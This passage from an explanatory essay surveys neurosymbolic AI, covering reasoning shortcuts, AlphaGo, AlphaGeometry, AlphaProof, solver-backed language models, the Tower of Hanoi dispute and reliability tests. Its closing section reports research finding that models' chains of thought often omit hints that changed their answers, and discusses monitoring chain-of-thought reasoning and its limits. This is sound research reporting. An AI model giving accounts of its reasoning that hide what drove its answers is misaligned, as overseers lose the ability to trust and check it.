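The most direct remedy is for people to label the symbols as well as the answers. In the four-digit puzzle, labeling one 0 and one 1 is enough, because the sums determine the rest. Real tasks can need many more labels. Takemura and colleagues removed the shortcuts from the dashcam task only by specifying the meaning of all 21 symbols, and neither of their methods worked on a similar driving task. The researchers used a few artificial examples per task, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts to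 remove.

In the worst case, people have to label every combination of symbols, because a flexible network could read the symbols correctly in the labeled combinations and wrongly in the others. Twenty-one yes-or-no symbols have about 2.1 million combinations. Another method needs only a few labeled pictures of each symbol and classifies new pictures by their similarity to these prototypes. This works only if pictures of the same thing end up close together in the network's representation, which is much easier with digits than with street scenes.

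Another idea is to let the network form its own symbols and have a person work out their meanings afterwards. If the network has only shuffled the labels for the digits, the person can rename them. But if it labels both 2s and 5s as 4, renaming can't separate them.

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts that people have named, which serve as its symbols, then uses only those predictions to produce the answer. People can inspect and correct these concepts. But as Marra and colleagues point out, someone must first choose a suitable vocabulary and usually label examples of each concept. This gives up one attraction of hybrids, which is that they can learn symbols from answers alone.

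The bottleneck can also leak, because the first stage usually outputs probabilities, which can carry information beyond the named concepts. For example, a network might give "red light" a probability of 0.97 when an ambulance is behind the car and 0.99 when there isn't one. A person would read both as "yes", but a second stage that learns from data can use the difference. The model then acts on information that isn't in its list of concepts, so an explanation in terms of those concepts leaves it out. Rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1 removes this extra information, but accuracy may fall if the list lacks something the task needs.

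Learning the second stage allows more shortcuts, because the rule can be wrong as well as the symbols. Suppose a model must output 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 if it is even, and the training data never show an even digit followed by an odd one. The model could represent odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then learn to subtract the second from the first. This works on all the training data but gives −1 for the missing combination. Labeling the symbols wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because the symbols are sensible and only the rule is wrong.

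### Letting a pretrained model name the concepts

Models trained on huge numbers of captioned images already connect words to pictures, so some bottleneck models use them to label concepts and need no human labels. The review by Marconato and colleagues gives a plausible reason to expect good results: matching so many images to captions probably requires a model to separate basic concepts such as color and shape.

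A hybrid may inherit the pretrained model's mistakes. The review cites studies from 2025 in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. Newer models may do better, but a person would still have to check the labels for the particular concepts and pictures being used. The review also describes language models that wrote programs with badly grounded symbols and still reached high accuracy, a failure that resembles a reasoning shortcut.

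### Using more varied tasks

Symbols that work for one task may fail at another, so training on several tasks at once can remove shortcuts. In the 2023 experiments, networks that learned only to add a few pairs of digits had symbol scores of about zero, and those that learned only to multiply them scored between 38 and 78. Networks that learned to do both scored at least 98.

Adding training tasks can rule out unintended meanings. In our four-digit puzzle, also training on the products 0 × 3 = 0 and 1 × 2 = 2 reduces the 16 possible assignments to four, because a sum and a product together determine which two numbers are in a pair but not which is which. Replacing the products with the question of whether the first digit is larger than the second also leaves four, and using all three tasks leaves only the intended assignment. However, each extra task needs its own training answers, and outside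 arithmetic it may not be obvious which tasks would separate the symbols. For the car, an emergency rule would help only if training included emergencies with pedestrians in the road.

Changing the training objective can also help. If the network must redraw each picture from its symbols, it can't give two different digits the same reading, which cuts the 16 assignments to eight. But it can still swap symbols, because it can draw a 1 from the symbol "2" as easily as from "1". Redrawing a street scene is also far harder than redrawing a digit.

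### Human correction and honest doubt

People can also correct symbols while a system is in use. Someone who sees the system report "red light" for a pedestrian can change the symbol, and the network can train on the correction. But the mistake is hard to notice because the car stopped as it should have, so a reviewer who looks only at wrong decisions would miss it.

Ordinary hybrids tend to be very confident even about badly grounded symbols, so their confidence is a poor guide to which symbols need checking. A method called BEARS trains several networks on the same task and encourages them to find different solutions. One network might label pedestrians as red lights, and another might label red lights as pedestrians. Averaging their outputs gives each of these two symbols a probability of 50%, while both networks agree about green lights. As with the two blurred digits, a single network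 with independent outputs can't express this kind of doubt.

BEARS requires training about five to ten networks, and it doesn't repair the symbols. Its uncertainty mainly helps people decide what to label next. A newer method, NeSyDM, needs only one network, which fills in the symbols step by step so that each can depend on the others. In experiments it matched or improved on BEARS. But low uncertainty doesn't prove that the symbols are right, since all the networks in a group may have learned the same shortcut.

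### Proofs about misread symbols

Engineers sometimes want a mathematical proof that a system is safe, for example that a car always stops for pedestrians. A proof checker works on symbols, not actual pedestrians, so the engineers have to state the property in symbols and rely on a trained network to determine when each symbol is true.

In the car with the shortcut, "pedestrian" is never true. The statement "if there is a pedestrian, the car stops" therefore holds automatically, and a correct proof checker will accept it. The checker will also pass the ambulance, since in an emergency it goes only when "pedestrian" is false. Both proofs are valid, but the ambulance still drives at people because "pedestrian" is false even when they are in front of it.

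DeepProbLog's answers always obey its rules, whatever the network has learned to call a pedestrian, so obeying the rules is no evidence that the symbols are right. To find the mistake, someone has to check how the network applies the symbol to pictures of real pedestrians, in the conditions where the vehicle will drive. That check can estimate how often the symbol is wrong, but it can't prove that the network will recognize the next pedestrian.

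## Which combinations of the two have worked best?

Most of the clearest successes in combining neural networks with explicit reasoning come from problems that are already expressed in symbols. Pedestrians are hard to turn into symbols, but a Go position is already a list of which points hold a black stone, a white stone or nothing, and a program can easily tell these apart. In these systems, a network proposes a move, a step or a whole solution, and an explicit procedure searches among the proposals or checks them.

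### Why guessing and checking works

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions, but confirming a guess of 83 × 97 takes only one multiplication.

This means that the guesser doesn't have to be very good. If each guess has an independent probability p of being right, the probability that at least one of k guesses is right is

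1 − (1 − p)^k

If each guess has a 1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 63% for 100 guesses and 99% for 500. Without a checker, the 500 guesses would still contain about five right answers, but nobody would know which. The percentages assume the guesses are independent, but a network that misses an idea once tends to miss it again, so the actual gain is smaller.

The design also avoids much of the difficulty of training a network together with a logic engine. In digit addition, the network outputs hidden symbols, and the training program has to work out how a wrong total should change each of them. When a network instead proposes a solution, its output is already in the checker's notation. The training program can keep the proposals that pass and make the network more likely to produce similar ones, without differentiating a rule or counting all the ways an answer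 could arise. The checker needs no training, so it can't learn the network's mistakes.

But if good proposals are very rare, nearly every verdict is "no", and the network learns almost nothing. This happens when an untrained network guesses the digits in long sums. The best-known systems each avoid this problem in some way.

### AlphaGo's search

AlphaGo, which DeepMind introduced in 2016, used two kinds of neural network inside a tree search. A policy network gave every legal move a probability, which reflected how promising it looked. A value network estimated who would win from a given position. The search looked ahead through sequences of moves and replies, using the networks to choose which lines of play to explore further.

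A later version, AlphaGo Zero, chose the next move to explore by giving each move a a score of roughly

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, P(a) is the probability the policy network gives the move, N is the number of times the search has explored any move from this position, n(a) is the number of times it has explored this one, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has explored move A eight times and move B once. The network gave A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.1, but the average values are 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. A scores 0.3 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.5 and B scores 0.5 + 0.1 × 3/2 = 0.65, so the search explores B next. If B keeps doing well, the search will keep returning to it, and the program will eventually play it even though the network gave A a higher probability.

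AlphaGo Zero trained by playing against itself. After each game, gradient descent adjusted the network so that its initial move suggestions came closer to the moves the search selected, and its predictions of the winner came closer to the actual result. Every game has a winner, so self-play gives useful feedback even while the network is still a weak player.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) measured how much search improved a neural network's play. They used Elo ratings, on which a player with a 200-point lead should win about three games in four. Playing its first choice without any search, the network had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the professional Fan Hui in 2015. Learned intuition alone was therefore enough for professional-level play. Adding search raised the rating to 5,185.

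The rules of Go determine who has won a finished game, but the search rarely reaches the end of a game and mostly relies on the value network's estimates, so it doesn't prove that a move is good. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman program with a similar design, by steering it into positions that it misjudged.

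### AlphaGeometry's extra points

A geometry engine derives each new fact from earlier ones, so it can do better than estimate. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined such an engine with a language model to make AlphaGeometry. They explain how it works with the simple problem of proving that if sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC are equal, the angles at B and C are also equal.

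The engine applies its rules to the known facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats until it proves the theorem or finds nothing new. An algebraic component handles equations between angles, ratios and distances. In this problem the engine stops without a proof, because it can reason only about points already in the diagram. The language model then adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so the engine can deduce that their angles match, which completes the proof. On harder problems, the model and the engine alternate until the engine reaches the conclusion or the program runs out of attempts.

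Very few machine-readable geometry proofs existed, so Trinh and colleagues made their own. They generated almost a billion random sets of starting conditions, let the engine deduce what it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. For example, if H is the point where two altitudes of a triangle ABC cross, the engine can prove that the line AH is perpendicular to BC. The proof uses D and E, the points where the altitudes meet the sides, but stating the theorem doesn't require them. The training data therefore include D and E as part of the solution, and the model learns to add points like them. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which needed extra points. Because every example came with a valid proof, the model never had to learn from a long run of failures.

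The researchers tested several combinations on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students.

| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing complete proofs | 0 |
| Best earlier program, which uses algebra | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points from hand-written rules | 18 |
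| Engine with points from the trained model | 25 |

The engine alone solved almost half the problems, and the trained model added another 11. GPT-4, a much larger general model from 2023, added only one when it replaced the trained model.

A later study casts doubt on whether a trained network was essential to these results. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, used no neural network. Their own engine solved 15 of the 30 problems, and adding points at random raised this to 25. Choosing points with some special property, such as a midpoint that also lies on a circle, raised it to 28. On a larger set of 409 problems, with similar time limits, AlphaGeometry solved 43%, while their engine solved 50% with random points and 64% with special points.

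The comparison isn't entirely fair to AlphaGeometry's language model, because Duan and colleagues had an engine that was about 20 times as fast and could handle some deductions that AlphaGeometry's couldn't. Random points might do much worse with AlphaGeometry's engine. Still, a good enough engine seems able to make up for very crude guesses, at least in this narrow field.

Duan and colleagues also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs was wrong. In a 2020 problem, one step assumed that three points lay on a line, which the proof hadn't established. They suspect a programming error. AlphaGeometry's deductions guided its search throughout, but the engine that produced them was also the only automatic check on them.

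Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, report that AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original AlphaGeometry. Its formal language could express 88% of those problems, up from 66%, so about three-quarters of the problems it failed to solve were ones its language couldn't express.

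### AlphaProof and Lean

Lean is a programming language that can express most of modern mathematics, and it comes with a proof checker. Its kernel, a small core program, has to accept every step of a proof. This is safer than relying on a large engine, because a mistake elsewhere in the software can't make the kernel accept a false proof.

Suppose we want to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. We write the numbers as 2k and 2m, then look for a whole number that gives 2k + 2m when doubled. Lean doesn't supply this number. If a network proposes k × m, the algebra fails and Lean rejects the step. If it proposes k + m, Lean confirms that 2(k + m) = 2k + 2m and the proof is complete. In a longer proof, an accepted step usually leaves some smaller goals, and the network proposes a step for each.

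AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, combines a language model with the learning method previously used to master Go and chess. The company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof searches through possible proof steps in Lean and trains the model on each proof that passes formal checking. The checking guides both the search and the learning.

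AlphaProof needed far more formal problems than people had written, so its developers used a version of the language model Gemini to translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean. Gemini produced many variants, for a total of 80 million statements according to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Nature Asia's press release for the Nature paper on the method. Some of the translations must have been wrong, but that did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. The problems also ranged from easy to very hard, so AlphaProof could succeed at some from the beginning.

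For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept learning during the test. It generated variations on the contest problem, tried to prove them, and updated its weights using the proofs that worked until it could solve the original.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. People also translated all six problems into formal language for the systems beforehand.

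### Checking a proof after the search

Since then, language models have begun to find difficult proofs while writing ordinary mathematical prose, which has changed how they use proof checkers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. An internal OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that smooth motion breaks down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the system consisted of 10,000 AI agents and that the formal version of the proof passed Lean's checks.

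The formal check seems to have come at the end. OpenAI released a written proof together with a Lean version. According to a brief news report, *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026), the agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and then spent 17 hours on formal verification. They could still have run smaller formal checks along the way, but this order suggests that they relied mostly on their own judgment to tell promising lines of argument from dead ends, which is Lean's role in AlphaProof.

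Checking afterwards can let the agents explore more possibilities, because a prose argument can take much larger steps than a formal one and leave routine details for later. But the agents may spend days building on a false step that Lean would have rejected at once. The finished proof is equally trustworthy either way, because the kernel checks it the same way however it was found.

With a proof checker, human readers no longer need to follow every line of the argument, but they do need to make sure that the formal theorem matches the intended one. For example, if the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes problem had let a fluid start from rough motion instead of smooth motion, the problem would have been easier, and Lean would have accepted a correct solution to it.

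### Language models that write for solvers

A language model can translate a question asked in ordinary language into logic or code and let another program work out the answer. Yang, Shao and colleagues describe several early examples in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence: Towards Improving the Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*. Logic-LM and LINC translate a problem into logical formulas for a solver, PAL writes a Python program and runs it, and LLM+P writes a description that planning software can use.

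This prevents small errors from adding up over a long chain of reasoning, as misread digits do in long sums. A solver can also handle problems that no one could work through by hand. Marra and colleagues point out that some logic solvers can deal with millions of variables.

But the solver can only work on the problem it receives. Suppose a model reads: "Everyone who passed the exam had studied. Ana studied. Did Ana pass?" We can't tell, because some people may have studied and failed. If the model translates the first sentence as "everyone who studied passed", the solver will validly deduce that Ana passed, and a user who reads the proof without comparing its formulas with the original sentences could easily find it convincing.

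If the model forgets a bracket or uses an undefined name in its translation, the solver reports an error and the model can try again. But if the model swaps "passed" and "studied", the formula is still well-formed and only its meaning changes, so the solver reports no error.

The success rate of automatic translation varies a lot with the task and the model. In 2022, Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found that the best language model they tried translated only 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly into a formal language. Duan and colleagues had similar trouble when they assembled their 409 geometry problems. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to translate a starting set of over 2,000 problems. Their formal language could express only about half of the set, and fewer than 20% of the set was translated automatically and then passed a numerical test. The automatic method therefore succeeded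 on less than 40% of the problems that could be translated, and people had to correct the rest. Newer models are probably much better at this, but these results help explain why Google DeepMind had people translate the 2024 contest problems.

These figures mostly cover translations that failed visibly, so they don't measure how often a wrong translation passes the checks. The numerical test calculates coordinates for every point in the diagram and checks that the statement to be proved is true of them. It catches many mistranslations, because a garbled theorem is usually false. It would miss a translation that made the problem easier, for example by assuming that a triangle has two equal sides, because the theorem would still be true.

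A language model can also work with a checker in a loop. The model proposes a solution, the checker finds a case in which it fails, and the model uses this counterexample to try again. In *AI That Is Simultaneously Logical and Intuitive*, the computer scientist Aaron Bembenek describes two weaknesses of this loop. The model may keep making the same wrong guess, because nothing forces its guesses to be consistent with the counterexamples it has seen. The checker has no access to the idea behind a guess, so it can't choose the counterexample that would best show what is wrong with that idea. Bembenek plans to build systems in which every piece of data has a logical form and a learned representation that change together. His plan is a proposal for a three-year project, so it is too early to say whether such systems will work better than the loop.

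### A solver without a network

If the checker contributes so much, how far could a system get with no neural network? Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tested this with AlexNot, a purely symbolic program for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of colored grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule, so neither a fixed list of rules nor a lot of practice on other puzzles is enough.

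AlexNot searches for a short program that reproduces the example pairs. It starts with suggestions from hand-written pattern matchers, which detect things people notice easily, such as movement or the number of objects. It then changes and recombines programs, keeping those that are simple and make few errors. This is still guessing and checking, with hand-written code supplying the guesses. The result is a program that a person can read.

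AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles (13.33%). Each puzzle took about 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger compare this with the top three entries in the 2025 competition, which ARC Prize (2025) lists at 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%. AlexNot came close to the third-place score and was over 5,000 times cheaper, but those entries were scored on a different, private set of puzzles.

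When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that had won in 2025, the resulting system scored 31.53% on the competition's live leaderboard. NVARC alone scored 24.03% in the final ranking. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the live leaderboard and the final ranking use different puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves. Still, the result suggests that the two systems solve somewhat different puzzles.

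Both scores are far below those of the best language models. In February 2026, Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* reported 85.28% on the same public puzzles that AlexNot attempted, more than six times AlexNot's score, and newer models have scored higher. AlexNot's only clear advantage is its lower cost.

Symbolica's result is also evidence for combining the two approaches, because its agents write Python code and run it. In the company's tests, this ability raised GPT 5.2's score by 10 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 20. The comparison is close to the experiment needed to test Marcus's claim about Claude Code, which would run the same model inside and outside a symbolic program. However, the company was testing its own product on one kind of puzzle, and models that started out stronger had less room to improve.

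### When the checker is weak or missing

The example pairs in an ARC puzzle are an imperfect check, because a program can reproduce all of them and still give the wrong answer for the new grid. Similarly, a hybrid can get every training sum right while misreading the digits. Software tests have the same weakness, since they cover only the cases that someone thought of.

Even a small error rate in the checker matters a great deal when most proposals are wrong. Suppose that a fraction p of the proposals are right, and that the checker accepts all of these but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted proposals that are right is

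p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If 1% of guesses are right and the checker accepts 5% of the wrong ones, only about 17% of accepted answers are right. If the checker accepts only 0.1% of the wrong ones, that share rises to 91%. Making more guesses doesn't raise the share, because accepted right and wrong answers increase in the same proportion. Training on the accepted answers can make things worse, since the network learns to produce whatever passes, including the mistakes the checker misses.

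Go, geometry and formal mathematics are unusual because a program can check an answer with little computation and almost always be right. In many other tasks, a program can check only part of the work. In Bembenek's example, software could test whether an essay's argument is consistent, but not whether its tone is right. In medicine, the real test of a treatment plan may be the patient's health several years later, and a doctor can't try 500 plans on the same patient to see which works.

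## Does a language model that reasons in words already join them?

Even where no program can check a whole answer, a language model can check some of its own work by writing out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The words are discrete symbols, and a trained network picks each one, so a model that reasons this way may already combine learned intuition with symbolic reasoning. If so, the combination came from training and scale, without anyone building a logic engine. The evidence that a chain of thought helps a model solve problems is much stronger than the evidence that it shows people how the model solved them.

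### Working on paper

A language model produces one token at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can complete before producing that token. It then adds the token to the text and starts again, so it can use what it has written much as a person uses scratch paper. To multiply 47 by 36, a model can write that 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add the two to get 1,692. If it doesn't write the intermediate results, it has to fit the whole calculation into the passes that produce the answer.

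*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't carry out more than six steps of a simple task in one turn when they had to answer without first reasoning in words.

The rules of arithmetic determine each line of a conventional program's calculation, but a network chooses each line of a chain of thought, and nothing forces that line to follow from the one before. If a model multiplying 47 by 36 writes 47 × 6 = 272 instead of 282, it may notice the mistake, or it may continue and answer 1,682. This is why Mättas and colleagues don't count reasoning in ordinary language as neurosymbolic. Their definition leaves open how well a network can learn to follow rules without being forced to.

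### Olympiad proofs and ARC puzzles

A language model can learn to follow rules of reasoning very well, judging by mathematics contests. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Unlike AlphaProof a year earlier, both models read the problems in ordinary language and wrote their proofs in prose within the time limit for human contestants. People graded the proofs. A false step can ruin a proof, so the models must have written long arguments in which nearly every step was valid. Their training may have included problems with automatically checked answers, in which case a symbolic program helped during training but not during the contest.

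According to ARC Prize, which runs the ARC tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the colored-grid puzzles that AlexNot attempted, in November 2026. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the example grids with small interactive environments similar to video games. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test software and 100% with software adapted for OpenAI's models.

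The standard score is fairer for comparing models. The 30-point difference shows how much the surrounding software can contribute, as Marcus argued about Claude Code. But such software can help in ways that have little to do with logical rules, such as by keeping a better record of earlier moves.

### Is the symbolic help coming from outside?

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that language models still need a separate symbolic component. Marcus has complained that chatbots sometimes get unacknowledged help from running code, so people credit the network with reasoning that ordinary software did. Belle and Marcus concede that it is debatable whether a Python interpreter makes a system neurosymbolic in the same way that a logic solver does.

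Belle and Marcus also argue that the networks are unreliable on their own. Logical reasoning should still work when the names in a problem change, but they find it plausible that language models do well on problems like those in their training data and struggle with slight variations. They conclude that a logic solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable".

The argument about tools explains some successes better than others. An interpreter helps a lot with a long calculation, but much less with finding and writing a proof in prose. The argument also becomes impossible to refute if its supporters credit every success to the tools and blame every failure on the network. Tests that don't allow tools avoid this problem.

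### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Belle and Marcus cite one such test, an Apple study that started a public argument about whether these models reason at all. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles that they could make gradually harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

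In another puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move.

The models solved the small puzzles, did worse as the puzzles grew, and eventually failed every time. On the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse came at around eight disks. Models that wrote long chains of thought could solve larger puzzles than versions of the same models that didn't, although the extra reasoning helped little on the easiest puzzles and sometimes hurt. As they approached the collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they had plenty of room for more. Surprisingly, they failed at about the same point even when they were told how to solve the puzzle and only had to carry out the steps.

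Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus, a language model, with most of the writing.) The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also thought the models were cutting their Tower of Hanoi answers short. At about ten tokens per move, a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000 tokens, more than some of the models could write. One model's output gave the pattern and then stopped, with a note that this was to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

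Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that most models had already failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, so the models weren't running out of space.

Two later studies support them on the Tower of Hanoi. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks onward and often moving the same disks back and forth endlessly. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*,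 let a model see the result of each move before choosing the next, but this didn't delay the collapse either.

By contrast, when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini on only solvable cases of the river puzzle, it easily solved those with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

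Small error rates on individual moves would produce much of the sudden collapse, even if no ability disappeared. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it will solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle almost never. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks but before move 50 with 12.

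Lawsen's test and the original one measured different abilities. The models could write down the general method but couldn't follow it reliably for hundreds of moves. Ordinary computers follow such methods without error, which seems a good reason to give a language model an interpreter. Shojaee and colleagues object that this would reveal nothing about the model's own reasoning, just as letting students use software in a calculus exam would reveal little about whether they understand calculus. That is a fair reason to leave tools out of their experiment, but not to avoid them when the aim is to solve the problem.

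### Right once or right every time

The models in these puzzle experiments date from 2025, and current ones are much more reliable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on questions most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam. None of the models could use tools.

The exam has 136 groups of four questions. The questions in a group require the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, so the exam comes close to testing Belle and Marcus's suspicion about slight variations. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times. From the results, they estimated how often a model gets a single question right on one try and how often it gets all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The table gives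 both estimates for four of the models. The last two columns show the stricter score for two types of question.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, math and rule-following | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |

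Models with similar single-try accuracy can differ widely in consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by about four points on one try, but by almost 19 points when every answer has to be right. The scores probably understate everyday reliability, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development.

GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes are also unusual in that it tends to fail the same few questions every time. If each try had an independent 97.8% chance of success, it would get a question right on all 16 tries only about 70% of the time, but it does so much more often. Asking again therefore rarely helps, and allowing four tries at each question raises its score by only a tenth of a point.

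Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging the direction of an arrow. In the digit addition experiments, the hybrid's errors also came from reading the pictures, not from the arithmetic. People, by contrast, did best on vision and worst on math and rule-following in the larger set of questions from which Kelly and colleagues chose the exam. Even on the final exam, individual people got 9% of the questions wrong, so an occasional mistake on an easy question can't show that a system can't reason.

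Some of the best evidence that chains of thought do symbolic work comes from comparing different amounts of reasoning. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort, its strict score on math and rule-following fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. More reasoning seems to help a model follow rules but not see better. But the size of the effect varies a lot between models, and Gemini 4 Neon did about as well overall at low effort as at its highest setting.

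These results are hard to reconcile with Belle and Marcus's conclusion that a separate logic solver is unavoidable. On short problems, the best models follow rules almost perfectly without one, even when the wording changes. But 98% accuracy on short, easy questions is far less reliable than a proof checker, and even small error rates add up over thousands of steps. In terms of capability, these models combine intuition with reasoning well enough that the main reason to add symbolic tools is to make long chains of steps dependable.

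### Does the writing explain the answer?

Anyone can read a chain of thought, but to treat it as the inspectable knowledge that neural networks lack, a reader needs to know whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. A model could write a plausible argument that doesn't match how it reached the answer, as people do when they misreport the causes of their own choices.

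The usual test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask it again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is B, and it switches to B. If such switches happen more often than chance would explain, the hint must be affecting the answers. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The design resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, with the hint in place of the stockings' position.

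In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic reported results from this test in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. A reader would usually have seen an argument for B that didn't mention the hint.

These figures are worrying, but they don't show that three-quarters of all written reasoning is misleading. A model can copy a hinted answer without working it out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. But it may be unable to finish a long calculation without writing down the intermediate results. Chains of thought should therefore be most informative when the task is too hard to do without them.

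Even then, the model's final answer can differ from the result of its reasoning. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 failures in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text, mostly among the smallest models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

A chain of thought can be useful for oversight without being completely faithful. Even incomplete reasoning can help a monitor, which is a person or program that watches an AI system for bad behavior. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three kinds of test for this usefulness. An intervention test changes something in the input, as the hint test does, and checks whether the reasoning reveals the effect. A process test checks whether the reasoning shows how the model solved a problem, and an outcome-property test checks whether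 it reveals some feature of the final output. OpenAI's summary of this work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reports that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Bengio, Bloom and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from many AI companies and institutes, also describes this monitoring as a valuable opportunity for safety, but warns that it would miss some misbehavior.

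In the Apple study, Shojaee and colleagues used puzzle simulators to check every candidate solution in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right solution early and then wasted effort on wrong ones, while on harder puzzles it found the right solution late or never. Such inspection depends on what a company chooses to show as well as on what the model writes. The researchers couldn't check OpenAI's reasoning models this way because OpenAI didn't give them access to the full reasoning.

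### Reasoning that nobody can read

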